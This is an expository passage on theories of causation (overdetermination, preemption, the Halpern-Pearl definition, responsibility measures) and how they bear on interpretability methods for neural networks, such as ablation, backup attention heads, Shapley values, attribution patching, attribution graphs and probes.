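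Some philosophers reject one of these premises. Lynne Rudder Baker argued that if the second premise threatens ordinary explanations of what people do, we should give it up, because those explanations are more secure than any metaphysical principle. Eugene Mills defended overdetermination on behalf of dualists. His defense needs two counterfactuals to be true: the mental cause would have produced the movement without the physical one, and the physical cause would have produced it without the mental one. Two gunmen who fire at once fit this pattern, since either could have fired alone. But if the desire supervenes on the neural state, the second counterfactual has an impossible "if" clause.

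Production matters for the third premise. If causation is only dependence, the movement can depend on several properties at once, and List and Menzies could even argue that it depends on the desire and not on its exact realiser. If causation is a kind of push, and the neurons supply all of it, the desire seems to have nothing left to contribute. But the premise assumes that the desire would have to supply a second push, and a property that is present because of its realiser may not need to add anything further.

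### Particular instances of properties

David Robb used this possibility in 1997 to answer the exclusion argument. Like the Macdonalds, he held that particular instances of properties, which he called tropes, do the causing, and that one instance can be both mental and physical. The redness of one brick is a trope, and a second brick of exactly the same shade has a redness of its own. Robb argued that "property" is ambiguous in Kim's argument. The first premise is true of types, the general properties that many things share, but the properties that bring about movements are tropes. If the man's desire and its neural realiser are a single trope, only one property produces the movement, and there is no second cause to exclude.

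The gunshot looks different, because its speed is a property of the bullet and its loudness is a property of the air. The speed and the loudness are presumably two tropes, and only the speed tears tissue.

Paul Noordhof objected in 1998 that Sosa's question about events can also be asked about tropes. Does the trope move the hand in virtue of being mental or in virtue of being physical? Robb answered that this question makes no sense. We can ask which of an event's many properties mattered, but a trope is not a further object with properties to choose between.

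That answer is not fully convincing. If one trope belongs to two types, it presumably resembles other desires in one respect and other neural states in another, and we can ask which respect mattered to the hand's movement. If Robb replies that these respects are only our ways of grouping tropes, he has to explain why the soprano's note doesn't have a single trope that we group both by its amplitude and by its meaning. The natural evidence for two tropes is that the glass would still have broken if the same sound had meant something different. This is Sosa's kind of test, so the trope view seems to depend on it.

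### Pulling the trigger

Guns are a difficult case for production even before we consider their loudness. *Two Concepts of Double Prevention* (Skow 2023) describes a firing mechanism that Jonathan Schaffer used as an example in 2000. When the gun is cocked, a catch called the sear holds back a compressed spring. Pulling the trigger moves the sear out of the way. The spring then uncoils and drives the striker into the back of the cartridge, the powder explodes, and the bullet leaves the barrel.

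The trigger moves the sear, which was keeping the spring from uncoiling, but it doesn't push the spring itself. It is therefore connected to the shot by double prevention, as Billy is to the bombing. The finger does perhaps a tenth of a joule of work, which goes into moving the trigger and the sear. The spring's energy came from whoever cocked the gun, and the bullet's 490 joules came from the powder.

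Dowe argues in *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects* that preventers and omissions are not causes. For example, someone who doesn't throw a rock at a window has not caused it to stay whole. This view seems to imply that pulling the trigger did not cause the victim's death. Its defenders could reply that the sear and the spring touch and exchange a little momentum as they part. But if any exchange of momentum is enough for causation, the sound waves that reach the victim also cause his death.

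The difficulty extends beyond triggers. As Skow reports, a bullet in the heart kills by double prevention, because it stops the heart from preventing the brain from dying for lack of oxygen. Muscles also contract by double prevention, because calcium stops the protein tropomyosin from blocking contraction. The thirsty man's neural state therefore moves his hand only by removing an obstacle inside his muscles. If the exclusion argument requires strict production, the neural state is ruled out as a cause of the movement along with the desire. If double prevention is allowed, the argument can no longer rest on the assumption that a cause of movement must supply the force behind it.

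Skow proposes a compromise that distinguishes between interrupting something that is already restraining a process and blocking something that would have restrained it later. He argues that only interruption is causation. The sear was already restraining the spring when the gunman pulled the trigger, whereas the enemy pilot never began to restrain Suzy. Interruption also fits Hall's principles better. Something that is restraining a process has to be connected to it locally, as the sear is to the spring. And the alarm clock raised a problem for transitivity only because Billy removed the threat before it could take effect.

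This gives the right answer about guns, but its implications in other cases are harder to accept. In a real case that Skow discusses, a judge named Tally learned that some brothers were riding out to kill a man named Ross. Tally telegraphed the operator in Ross's town not to deliver a warning, and the brothers killed Ross. The warning had not been preventing the killing before Tally intervened, so on Skow's view he did not cause the death. The view also implies that a doctor who disconnects a dying patient's life support does cause the death, because the machine was already keeping the patient alive. Skow suggests that disconnecting it may still be morally no worse than allowing the patient to die, if it would have been permissible never to connect it.

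The trigger also makes it harder to identify the relevant properties of a cause with the quantities it passes on. A gentle pull and a hard one both fire the gun, as long as the sear moves far enough to free the spring. The relevant property of the pull is that it moves the sear that far, which many different amounts of force can do.

### Programming for an effect

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit gave such properties a role without treating them as additional forces. In one of their examples, a sealed flask cracks as the water inside it boils. Particular molecules break the glass, and their momentum is the efficacious property, the one that physically produces the cracking. But the water's temperature made it almost certain that some molecules or other would strike hard enough. Jackson and Pettit said that the temperature "programs" for the cracking, much as a computer program ensures that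 the machine goes through suitable physical states without itself moving any electrons.

In *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem* (2017), Pettit defines programming more exactly. A higher-level property programs for an effect if its actual realiser gives rise to a realiser of the effect, and any other possible realiser would have done so too. In the picture machine, symmetry programs for the lamp's being lit, because all 32 symmetrical arrangements of dots would light it. If every neural state that could realise the man's desire would have made him reach for the glass, then the desire programs for his reaching. Pettit thinks this answers Kim more simply than List and Menzies do, because he can say that the neural property alone physically produces the reaching and still count the desire as relevant.

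*Causal Explanation* reports Kim's objection that a property of this kind provides information about the real causes but has no causal power itself, and argues that he was mistaken. The objection is fair if a property has to push something to be relevant. But by that standard the trigger's clearing the sear would also be merely informative, and nobody who wanted to prevent the shot would treat it that way.

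The loudness of the shot in Sosa's example does not program for the death. Patterns of moving air realise the loudness, and nearly all the patterns that would make the shot equally loud are harmless. Destroying every blank cartridge would not change this. Each bang would then come with a bullet, but a bullet's flight is not a way of being loud, just as low pressure is not a way for a barometer to fall. Loudness can program for other effects, such as waking the neighbours, and it could program for a death if the bang were powerful enough to kill by itself.

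Loudness can still be part of a property that programs for the death. Being loud, fast and well aimed is one such property, because every shot of that kind would kill. The definition requires only that all the realisers lead to the effect, so a property that programs for an effect still does so when an irrelevant detail is added. Pettit distinguishes programming from difference-making, which also requires the absence of the property to program for the absence of the effect. This condition excludes the irrelevant detail, because a shot that is fast, well aimed and silenced also kills.

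## Causes whose removal changes nothing

Sosa showed that the loudness of the shot was irrelevant by pointing out that the victim would have died without it. But the same can be true of the shot that killed him. If a second gunman was waiting to fire, the victim would have died without the first gunman's shot too, yet nobody would conclude that the first shot had nothing to do with his death. Production and difference-making differ most sharply in this case. The first gunman's bullet struck the victim and the second gunman's never left the gun, so an account based on production readily identifies the first shot as the cause. Anyone defending an account based on what would have happened otherwise has to explain why "he would have died anyway" shows that the loudness was irrelevant but not that the shot was.

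An effect can survive the removal of one of its causes in at least three kinds of case:

- Preemption: one cause acts while a backup stands ready to produce the same effect.
- Overdetermination: two or more causes act together, and each would have sufficed.
- Cancellation: a cause promotes the effect by one route and hinders it by another, and the two influences offset each other.

### The assassin's supervisor

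Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, describes a trainee assassin whose supervisor will shoot the victim if he loses his nerve. He fires, so she doesn't, and the victim dies. The death doesn't depend on his shot, because she would have fired if he had not.

Lewis could handle this case because he defined causation by chains of dependence. The trainee's bullet would not have been halfway to the victim if he had not fired. If the bullet had vanished at that point, the victim would have lived. Lewis's ban on backtracking means we still suppose that the trainee fired, so the supervisor would still have held her fire. The death therefore depends on the bullet in flight, which depends on the shot, so the shot is a cause.

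This works only if the backup stands down early enough. Suppose instead that both fire, and the supervisor's bullet arrives just after the trainee's has killed the victim. If the trainee's bullet had vanished in mid-air, the supervisor's would have killed the victim, so the chain is broken. Lewis called this late preemption. In the usual example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first.

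In other cases, nothing has to interrupt the backup. A sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers advance because the major is the superior officer. The sergeant's order may go just as far in their brains as it would have if the major had kept quiet. Lewis called this trumping, and it helped persuade him to replace dependence with influence.

Tracing chains of dependence also counts too many events as causes. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. He would not have ducked without the boulder, and once it was coming, he would not have survived without ducking. By Lewis's rule, the boulder was a cause of his survival. Hitchcock rejects this. He points out that to find the chain in the assassin story, we have to pick out an event that nobody mentioned and imagine a bullet disappearing, whereas the boulder story mentions every event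 in its chain. If people judged causes by tracing chains, they should find the boulder case easier to accept.

### Holding the backup still

Hitchcock's alternative needs no vanishing bullets. If the trainee had not fired, *and the supervisor had still not fired*, the victim would have lived. Let T be whether the trainee fires, S whether the supervisor fires, and V whether the victim dies, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

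- S = 1 − T
- V = 1 if T or S is 1, and otherwise 0

In the actual case, T is 1, S is 0 and V is 1. If we set T to 0 and compute the other variables from the equations, S becomes 1 and the victim still dies. If we instead hold S at its actual value of 0 and set T to 0, the victim lives. Hitchcock therefore calls the route from T to V active, and he counts an event as a cause if some active route connects it to the effect.

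By the same procedure, the boulder's fall is not a cause of the hiker's survival. If we hold fixed that he ducked, he survives whether or not the boulder falls. But someone could add a variable for whether the boulder is one metre from his head, too late for him to react, and hold that fixed instead. Then, without the fall, he sees nothing coming and doesn't duck, but the boulder is still there and hits him, so the fall counts as a cause of his survival. Hitchcock answers that a boulder that arrives without falling is too far-fetched to include in the model. That is reasonable, but it makes the test depend on a judgement about which possibilities to take seriously.

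The standard example of cancellation is Germund Hesslow's, from 1976. Contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis, a dangerous blood clot, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can cause it too. Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly risk is 2 in 10,000 for a woman who neither takes the pill nor becomes pregnant. The pill adds 3 in 10,000 and pregnancy adds 10. If 30 per cent of women who don't take the pill become pregnant, and none of those who take it do, the risk is 5 in 10,000 for both groups, and a trial comparing them would find no difference.

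If we hold pregnancy fixed by comparing only women who are not pregnant, the pill raises the risk from 2 to 5 in 10,000. Hitchcock notes that people sometimes ask about the effect through a single route and sometimes about the net effect of all routes. The net effect is the useful figure for a woman who might otherwise become pregnant, but the trial would have misled a woman who would not, because she faces only the extra risk.

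### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Freezing the supervisor doesn't help when two gunmen fire at once and both bullets strike the heart. The second gunman actually fired, so if we freeze him as he was, the victim dies whatever the first one does. Pearl and Joseph Halpern, another computer scientist, published a definition of causation in 2001 that covers such cases, and they revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, then simplified it. In the 2015 version, a candidate, which may be one variable's value or several values together, causes an effect if it meets three conditions:

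1. The candidate and the effect both actually occur.
2. We can freeze some set of other variables (perhaps none) at their actual values so that changing the candidate then removes the effect.
3. No smaller part of the candidate meets the first two conditions.

The definition handles late preemption correctly if the model includes a variable for whether each bullet hits a living victim. The supervisor's bullet did not. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the trainee's shot, the victim lives, so the trainee's shot is a cause. Nothing we can hold fixed makes the death depend on the supervisor's shot. Without these variables, the equations would be the same as for two simultaneous shots. The model therefore has to specify which bullet did the damage, which is a fact about production.

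Two shots, A and B, are fired at the same time, and either is enough to kill the victim. If we remove A, the victim still dies from B, and holding B at its actual value doesn't change that. So A alone is not a cause, and neither is B. Removing both shots saves the victim, but removing only one does not, so the two shots together are a cause and each is part of it. The 2001 version of the definition let us set B to 0 even though B was fired. The death then depends on A, and the same reasoning applies to B, so each shot counts as a cause by itself.

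The older version seems closer to what people would say about the gunmen, but it causes trouble by letting us alter the facts. Suppose a prisoner dies if Ann loads Bob's gun and Bob fires it, or if Carl loads and fires his own. Ann loads, Bob doesn't fire, and Carl does. If Bob had fired and Carl had not, the death would have depended on Ann's loading, so the 2001 version counted her loading as a cause. The 2005 revision removed that result, and it doesn't arise under the 2015 version.

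Whether each gunman counts as a full cause can also depend on how detailed the model is. Suppose we add variables for three ways of dying: from A alone, from B alone, and from both. We can then hold "from B alone" fixed at its actual value, which is no. Removing A now prevents the death, so A becomes a full cause. Halpern defends this result by arguing that someone who includes such variables cares how the death came about as well as whether it did.

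Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, used the 2001 version of the Halpern–Pearl definition of causation to measure a cause's degree of responsibility for an effect. The degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the effect depends on the cause. Anything that isn't a cause has degree 0. When two gunmen fire fatal shots simultaneously, the death depends on one shot only if the other is removed, so each has degree 1/2. With ten gunmen, each has degree 1/10. A voter in an election won 11–0 has degree 1/6, because five others would have to switch before that vote decided the result. In a 6–5 election, each winning vote has degree 1.

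The measure is less settled for preemption. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy 1/2 and Billy 0, because they say we have to imagine Billy not throwing. But we could instead hold fixed the fact that his rock never hit the intact bottle. That requires no changes, so under the definition as written, Suzy's degree should be 1.

Chockler and Halpern also describe a firing squad of ten marksmen in which only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, although their blanks are also loud. Each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10, because Chockler and Halpern define blame as expected responsibility given what a person knows.

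### A better silencer test

"He would have died anyway" is thus true of the loudness of Sosa's shot, of the trainee's shot and of each of two simultaneous shots. We can separate them with a further step:

| What we remove | Alone | With a further step |
|---|---|---|
| The shot's loudness | The victim dies | He dies, whatever else we freeze as it was |
| The trainee's shot | The victim dies | He lives if we freeze the supervisor as she was, not firing |
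| One of two simultaneous shots | The victim dies | He lives if we remove the other shot too |

Removing both the bullet and the loudness of the shot would save the victim, but so would removing the bullet alone, so the loudness adds nothing. When two simultaneous shots are each enough to kill, removing only one would not save the victim. Halpern's third condition, which requires that a cause have no unnecessary parts, therefore excludes the loudness but keeps both shots.

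The test gives the right answer even if the loudness of the shot determines whether the backup shooter fires. Suppose the supervisor has her back turned and will fire unless she hears a bang. If the trainee uses a silencer, she hears nothing and fires as well. But if we remove the noise while holding fixed that she didn't fire, the trainee's bullet still kills the victim. The loudness explains why the supervisor didn't fire, but it didn't contribute to the death.

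A harder case shows that equations alone are not enough to identify causes. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the assassin has decided not to add the poison. The drinker survives if there is an antidote or no poison, and both are true. This has the same form as the case of two simultaneous shots. Yet most people would say that each shot helped to kill the victim, and few would say that the antidote helped to save the drinker. Halpern's 2015 definition counts the antidote as part of a cause. He finds that tolerable, but also suggests ignoring imagined situations that are less normal than the actual one. Poisoned coffee is arguably less normal than unpoisoned coffee, whereas a day without gunfire is at least as normal as a day with it. This remedy matches what most people would say about both cases, but it makes causation depend partly on what is normal.

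### When either component is enough

A simple neural network can have the same structure. Suppose its output is on if component a or component b is on. For a given input, a and b are both on, and so is a third component, c, which has no connection to the output.

| Components removed | Output |
|---|---|
| a | On |
| b | On |
| c | On |
| a and c | On |
| b and c | On |
| a and b | Off |

A researcher who removes one component at a time gets the same result for all three and might conclude that none of them matters. When removing components, she sees a difference only if she removes a and b together. She could also start from an input that leaves all three off and switch them on one at a time. Either a or b then turns the output on, and c doesn't. This test shows what a component can do, but not what it did on a particular occasion. For example, the supervisor's gun would pass it even on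 a day when the supervisor never fired.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that researchers who study networks by intervening on them have adopted the counterfactual theory of causation without allowing for its known problems. One is overdetermination. If two active neurons are each enough to push a third close to its maximum, removing either one barely changes the third, so a search that removes one component at a time will miss both. Mueller thinks this is a real risk because trained networks contain a lot of redundancy, as shown by how often researchers can prune them with little loss of performance. Some kinds of feature may also have more redundant copies than others, in which case the search will systematically miss those kinds.

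Mueller treats backup components as preemption, and says that ordinary ablation would find the component that acts and miss only its backup. That is true only if the backup makes up for only part of the loss. If the backup were as reliable as the assassin's supervisor, removing either component alone would change nothing, so ablation would miss both.

The other problem is that dependence doesn't always pass along a chain of causes, as with the boulder. Many studies keep only the components whose removal changes the final output, so they can miss the steps by which a network builds an important feature. For example, one study of Pythia 70M, a small language model, identified a feature in a later layer that helps to continue sequences of numbers, but the study's diagram showed nothing leading into it. Mueller repeated the analysis, looking for what changed the feature instead of what changed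 the final output, and found earlier features that respond to particular numbers, lists of numbers, or numbers in increasing order. It is hard to know when to stop searching, because the analysis also found features that respond to numbered citations, which may reflect only the texts in the sample.

Mueller considers replacing the counterfactual theory of causation with one based on conserved quantities, like Salmon's, but it is hard to say what a language model conserves. Researchers can also intervene on a network whenever they like, so Mueller would keep counterfactuals and use them more carefully, by switching components on as well as off and by testing combinations. But there are too many combinations to test them all. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 144 attention heads, the components that move information from one position in a text to another. They form 10,296 pairs and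 487,344 triples.

Mueller also concedes that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push towards the same output, their effects usually add up, so removing any one of them makes some difference. The evidence for backup components was already much stronger.

### Backup heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, came across backups while studying how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, in which one of two people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. On average, the model's score for the right name was 3.56 higher than its score for the wrong one. Three attention heads, which they called name movers, seemed to do most of the copying of the right name to the output.

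Wang and colleagues then disabled all three, replacing their outputs with averages from similar sentences about unrelated people. The difference between the scores fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads had taken over, and they labelled the eight most influential backup name movers. Four closely resembled the original three, while others behaved quite differently, including one that paid more attention to the wrong name.

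The discovery affected what they could claim about their whole 26-head explanation. To check it, they removed the same heads from the full model and from their 26-head version, and compared what was left. The two agreed well for most choices of heads. But when they searched for bad cases, they found sets of heads for which the two differed by up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original score difference. An explanation can therefore match an intact model closely and fail badly once parts of the model are removed.

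Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla that was trained without dropout. Dropout therefore can't be the general explanation, though it may still have encouraged the backups in GPT-2.

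Researchers gave a language model 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. They measured the layer's direct effect, which is how much it adds to the score of the model's answer when everything else is held as it was in the intact run. They also measured its total effect, which is how much the score changes when later layers can respond to the replacement. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should have been at least as large. In the middle of the network, later layers made up for about 70 per cent of the loss.

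This happened in two ways. Some later attention layers contributed more than before, and certain late layers that normally push down the score of the leading answer pushed less once the layer that promoted it was gone. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda traced part of the second effect to small groups of neurons, and attributed another part of the repair to the step that rescales a model's internal activity before it produces an output. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and probably has no single mechanism.

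McGrath and colleagues asked which component is responsible for the output, the one that acted or the ones that would have compensated, and suggested that Halpern's work might help. Under his 2015 definition, the layer that acted is a cause, because the score falls when we remove that layer and hold the later layers as they were. The direct effect that McGrath and colleagues measured is already a test of this kind.

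This test can also count too many things as causes, though. Suppose one layer adds some amount to a score and a later layer always subtracts the same amount. The score never depends on the first layer. But if we freeze the later layer and remove the first, the score changes, so the first layer counts as a cause of a score it could never have affected. The example of the boulder and the hiker has the same problem, but in a network we can't dismiss the frozen state as far-fetched just by looking at it.

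### Searching for backups by removing things together

Recent methods look for backups directly. According to *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a 2025 study by Hang Chen and colleagues recovered either-or structures by combining interventions that damage a working run with interventions that repair a damaged one. Gong and colleagues start from a set of components already known to matter. They measure how much removing each candidate changes the output, first in the intact model and then with the known set removed, and rank the candidates by how much the effect grows.

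They also proved an exact form of the silencer problem for networks. No measurement of single components in the intact model can always distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component, because the two can look identical until the main components are removed.

They tested the method on the name movers in GPT-2 small. In their version of the experiment, removing the three main heads lowered the score difference from 2.57 to 2.29, or about 11 per cent. Removing the eight backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. The method ranks a randomly chosen known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure dropped to about 40 per cent, which is no better than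 guessing. So the method's ranking depends on which heads are missing, not just on the amount of damage.

Gong and colleagues also ran a test much like Hitchcock's. They removed the name movers while freezing the eight known backups at their outputs from the intact run, and the score difference fell by a further 0.57. When they instead froze the eight heads their own method ranked highest, it fell by 0.90. The name movers therefore matter much more than their removal alone suggests.

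The evidence is thinner outside this well-studied example. In twelve further tests, the ranking agreed in direction with a separate measure of repair eleven times, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires a researcher to supply the main components first. If two components always act together and mask each other's effects, like a and b in the simple network, the researcher may not find any to start from.

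### Backup or counterweight?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that anything switches on when researchers remove a component. They propose that some parts of a model constantly counteract others. Removing the main component also ends the counteraction against it, which looks like repair. Self-repair would then resemble the contraceptive pill, which acts by two opposing routes at once, more than the assassin's supervisor.

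To compare the two ideas, they turned the main component down gradually. They gave four language models pairs of true and false statements that differed only in the fact asserted, and asked for a verdict. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons in steps from their normal value, at a setting of 1, through a neutral value at 0, to the value they would have had for the opposite statement, at −1. At each step they measured how much other components contributed to the verdict. A backup that waits for a failure should stay flat and then rise. A counterweight should follow a straight line:

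contribution = baseline + slope × setting

Of the 81 neurons and similar small components that the main neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 had a negative slope, which makes them counterweights, and the other 16 passed the main signal on. Lines fitted to three settings predicted the results at settings in between fairly well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

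Gong and colleagues call the backup name movers dormant, but by their own figures the eight backups together already contributed 0.57 to the score difference before any main heads were removed. Their contribution rose gradually as more main heads were removed, reaching 1.68. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, after removing ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text, one at a time. Backup activity grew, while the heads that normally suppress the leading answer weakened until they had almost no effect.

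A gradual response doesn't show which mechanism is at work, because several backups that switch on at different points would also produce a fairly smooth rise. Ahmad and colleagues studied a single task and mostly chose components whose effect on words like "true" and "false" was easy to read. Three of the ten heads in GPT-2 small did not follow their rule. Both mechanisms may well exist, even in the same model.

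Researchers can find a counterweight, which opposes the answer in the intact model, by removing it alone, because the answer then gets stronger. A dormant backup has no detectable effect until they remove the component it backs up.

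## What attribution scores and probes reveal about a model's features

Suppose a weather service trains a model to forecast storms from barometer readings. Changing the reading changes the forecast but not the storm, so the reading is causally relevant to the model's output but not to the storm. Asking which features matter can therefore be a question about the model or about the weather. Researchers score a model's features in many ways, and it is often unclear whether a score measures a feature's relevance to the model's output or to what the model predicts.

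### Inputs that are useless by themselves

A barometer reading is a sign of a storm, but a model can also rely on an input that has no statistical relation to what it predicts. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023; "XAI" is short for "explainable AI") takes the idea from a 2014 paper by Haufe and colleagues.

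Imagine a microphone that picks up both a speaker and a fan, and another beside the fan that picks up only the fan. Let s be 1 when the speaker is talking and 0 otherwise, and let n be 1 when the fan is on and 0 otherwise. Each is 1 half the time, independently of the other. The microphones record:

- x1 = s + n
- x2 = n

The best way to tell whether the speaker is talking is to compute x1 − x2, which equals s. Knowing x2 alone doesn't help, because the speaker talks half the time whether or not the fan is on. But when x1 is 1, the sound could be coming from either the speaker or the fan, and we need x2 to tell which. The speaker and the fan are independent, but they become correlated once we know what the first microphone recorded. This is the reverse of Reichenbach's common cause, where knowing the pressure removes the correlation between the barometer and the storm.

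According to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), several popular importance scores reduce to the model's weights when the model is linear. Here the weights are 1 and −1, so the fan's microphone looks as important as the speaker's. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) counts this as a failure, because it defines an important feature as one that is statistically related to the target.

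The scores do describe the model accurately, though. If someone unplugs the fan's microphone while the fan is running, the model will classify a silent room as containing speech. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the fan is related to the talking. People easily make this kind of mistake. For example, a doctor who hears that a blood test was "important" to a diagnosis will assume that the result is a sign of the disease.

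### Dividing the credit

Shapley values are a popular way of scoring inputs. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for dividing what a group achieves among its members. Applied to a model, the method starts with no inputs, adds them one at a time in some order, and records how much each one changes the expected output. An input's credit is its average contribution over all possible orders:

credit of i = average of [v(inputs before i, plus i) − v(inputs before i)]

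Here v is the output we expect when we know only the listed inputs. The credits add up to the difference between the model's output in this case and its average output.

Averaging each cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could be added avoids one problem with removing them one at a time. If two gunmen fire fatal shots at once, removing either shot alone doesn't prevent the death, so neither shot gets credit. If we add the shots instead, whichever we add first accounts for the death and the other adds nothing, so each gets half the credit on average, while a component unconnected to the outcome gets none.

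But a model can't run with half its inputs missing, so something has to fill the gaps. One option is conditioning, which fills in the values that usually accompany the known inputs. The other is intervention, which draws the missing values from their overall distribution, whatever the known inputs are. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, used a tiny example to show how much depends on this choice. A model receives x1 and x2 and simply outputs x1. In the data, the two inputs are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the input (1, 1), the expected outputs are:

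| Known inputs | Missing inputs filled by conditioning | Missing inputs filled by intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With conditioning, whichever input comes first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average credit of 0.25. With intervention, x2 never changes the expected output, so x1 gets 0.5 and x2 gets 0.

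Janzing and colleagues recommend intervention, because x2 cannot affect a program that ignores it. They distinguish a fact about the world from the number someone enters into the program. The numbers cause the output, so we can use Pearl's do-operator to work out what would happen if we set some of them, without knowing anything about causes in the world. Their target was SHAP, a widely used software package. Its creators had defined its scores by conditioning but used the overall distribution as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues argued that the approximation was the right method and that attempts to improve it were making it worse.

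*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that some researchers want to credit a feature that the model ignores if it influences the output indirectly, through related inputs. Suppose a bank's model uses postcodes but not ethnicity, and the two are closely related. An auditor may care about that relation even though changing the ethnicity on a form would not change the model's output. Other researchers find it paradoxical to credit a feature that has no effect on the model.

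Both choices also have practical drawbacks. Conditioning requires an accurate picture of how the inputs vary together. Intervention tests the model on combinations that may never occur, such as x1 = 1 with x2 = 0 in the tiny example. A model that output x2 instead of x1 would behave identically on all the real data, but intervention would swap the two inputs' credits. The swapped credits correctly describe how that model works, though they may surprise someone who has only seen the data.

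Suppressors can receive credit under both conditioning and intervention. Suppose the speaker is talking and the fan is off, so x1 is 1, x2 is 0 and the model's output is 1, which is 0.5 above its average. Conditioning gives each microphone a credit of 0.25. Intervention gives the speaker's microphone nothing, because its reading equals its average, and gives the whole 0.5 to the microphone beside the silent fan. Part of the intervention calculation combines x1 = 2 with x2 = 0, which is impossible because x1 can reach 2 only when the fan is on.

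*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes a third option, which uses knowledge of how the inputs affect one another. If x2 causes x1 in the world, setting x2 to 1 also makes x1 equal 1, and each gets 0.25; if x1 causes x2, x2 gets 0. This is a reasonable way to include indirect effects, but it needs causal knowledge that researchers often lack. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) more modestly recommends that researchers state which version they computed.

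### Gradients as estimates of an intervention

Computing Shapley values exactly takes a great many runs of the model. A quicker approach uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when we change one number very slightly. If that rate stayed constant, we could use it to predict the effect of any larger change.

Attribution patching applies this to a network's internal activity. Activation patching needs a separate run for each piece of activity that a researcher replaces. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all the replacements from one run on each input and one backward pass, which computes every gradient at once. If a is the original activity, a′ is the replacement and m is the measure of output, then

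estimated effect = sum over all the numbers in a of (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

The estimate is accurate when the output changes at a steady rate between a and a′, and can be badly wrong otherwise. For example, a slightly slower bullet would still kill, so the gradient is zero, and the estimated effect of stopping the bullet is also zero. The loudness of the shot gets the same estimate, even though the death depended on the bullet's speed and not on the noise.

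Networks often contain similar thresholds and ceilings. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−a), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Changing a from 6 to 0 lowers its value by about 0.50, but estimating the change from the gradient at 6 gives a fall of only 0.015. Changing a from 0 to 6 and using the gradient at 0 gives a rise of 1.5, which is three times the true change and more than the function's whole range.

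One remedy, called integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one. The credit for input i is then

(x_i − x′_i) × average of ∂f/∂x_i between x′ and x

where x′ is the baseline. For the logistic function, this gives exactly the right total. When there are several inputs, their credits still add up to the whole change in output, but how much each one gets can depend on the baseline.

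### Attribution graphs

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic extended this linear approach to chains of internal features in 2025. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) cites work by Ameisen and colleagues and by Lindsey and colleagues that year as the source of attribution graphs, which map the steps from a prompt to a model's output. To build one, researchers:

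1. Train a substitute for some of the model's layers that imitates what they do but uses only a few active features at a time.
2. Run a prompt and freeze the non-linear steps, including where attention looks, at the values they take on that prompt.
3. Draw a link from each active feature to the later features and outputs it contributes to.
4. Delete the weak links.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines the strength of a link as the earlier feature's activity multiplied by a weight. A feature with activity 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1 to the later feature. Sums of these contributions are exact in the frozen substitute because freezing makes it linear.

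The original model is not linear, and the substitute only approximates it, as *WASD* (2026) notes. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to image generators, includes extra error nodes for what the substitute does not reproduce. These nodes can affect later features, but nobody knows what they represent. Freezing attention also hides part of the computation, because removing a feature from the original model might change which positions later layers attend to, and the graph cannot predict that change.

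A graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers have to test it by intervening on that model. In the best-known example, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph included features that represented Texas, and when they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This is good evidence that the model worked out the state as an intermediate step, although it doesn't confirm every link in the graph. They also said they got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

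### Readable but unused

A probe, by contrast, tests whether a network's internal activity contains information about some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun. Researchers record the activity on many inputs and train a small model to predict the property from it. If the predictions are accurate on new inputs, the activity contains that information. But activity can contain information about a property without affecting the network's output, just as a neighbour can learn of a death from a bang that did nothing to cause it.

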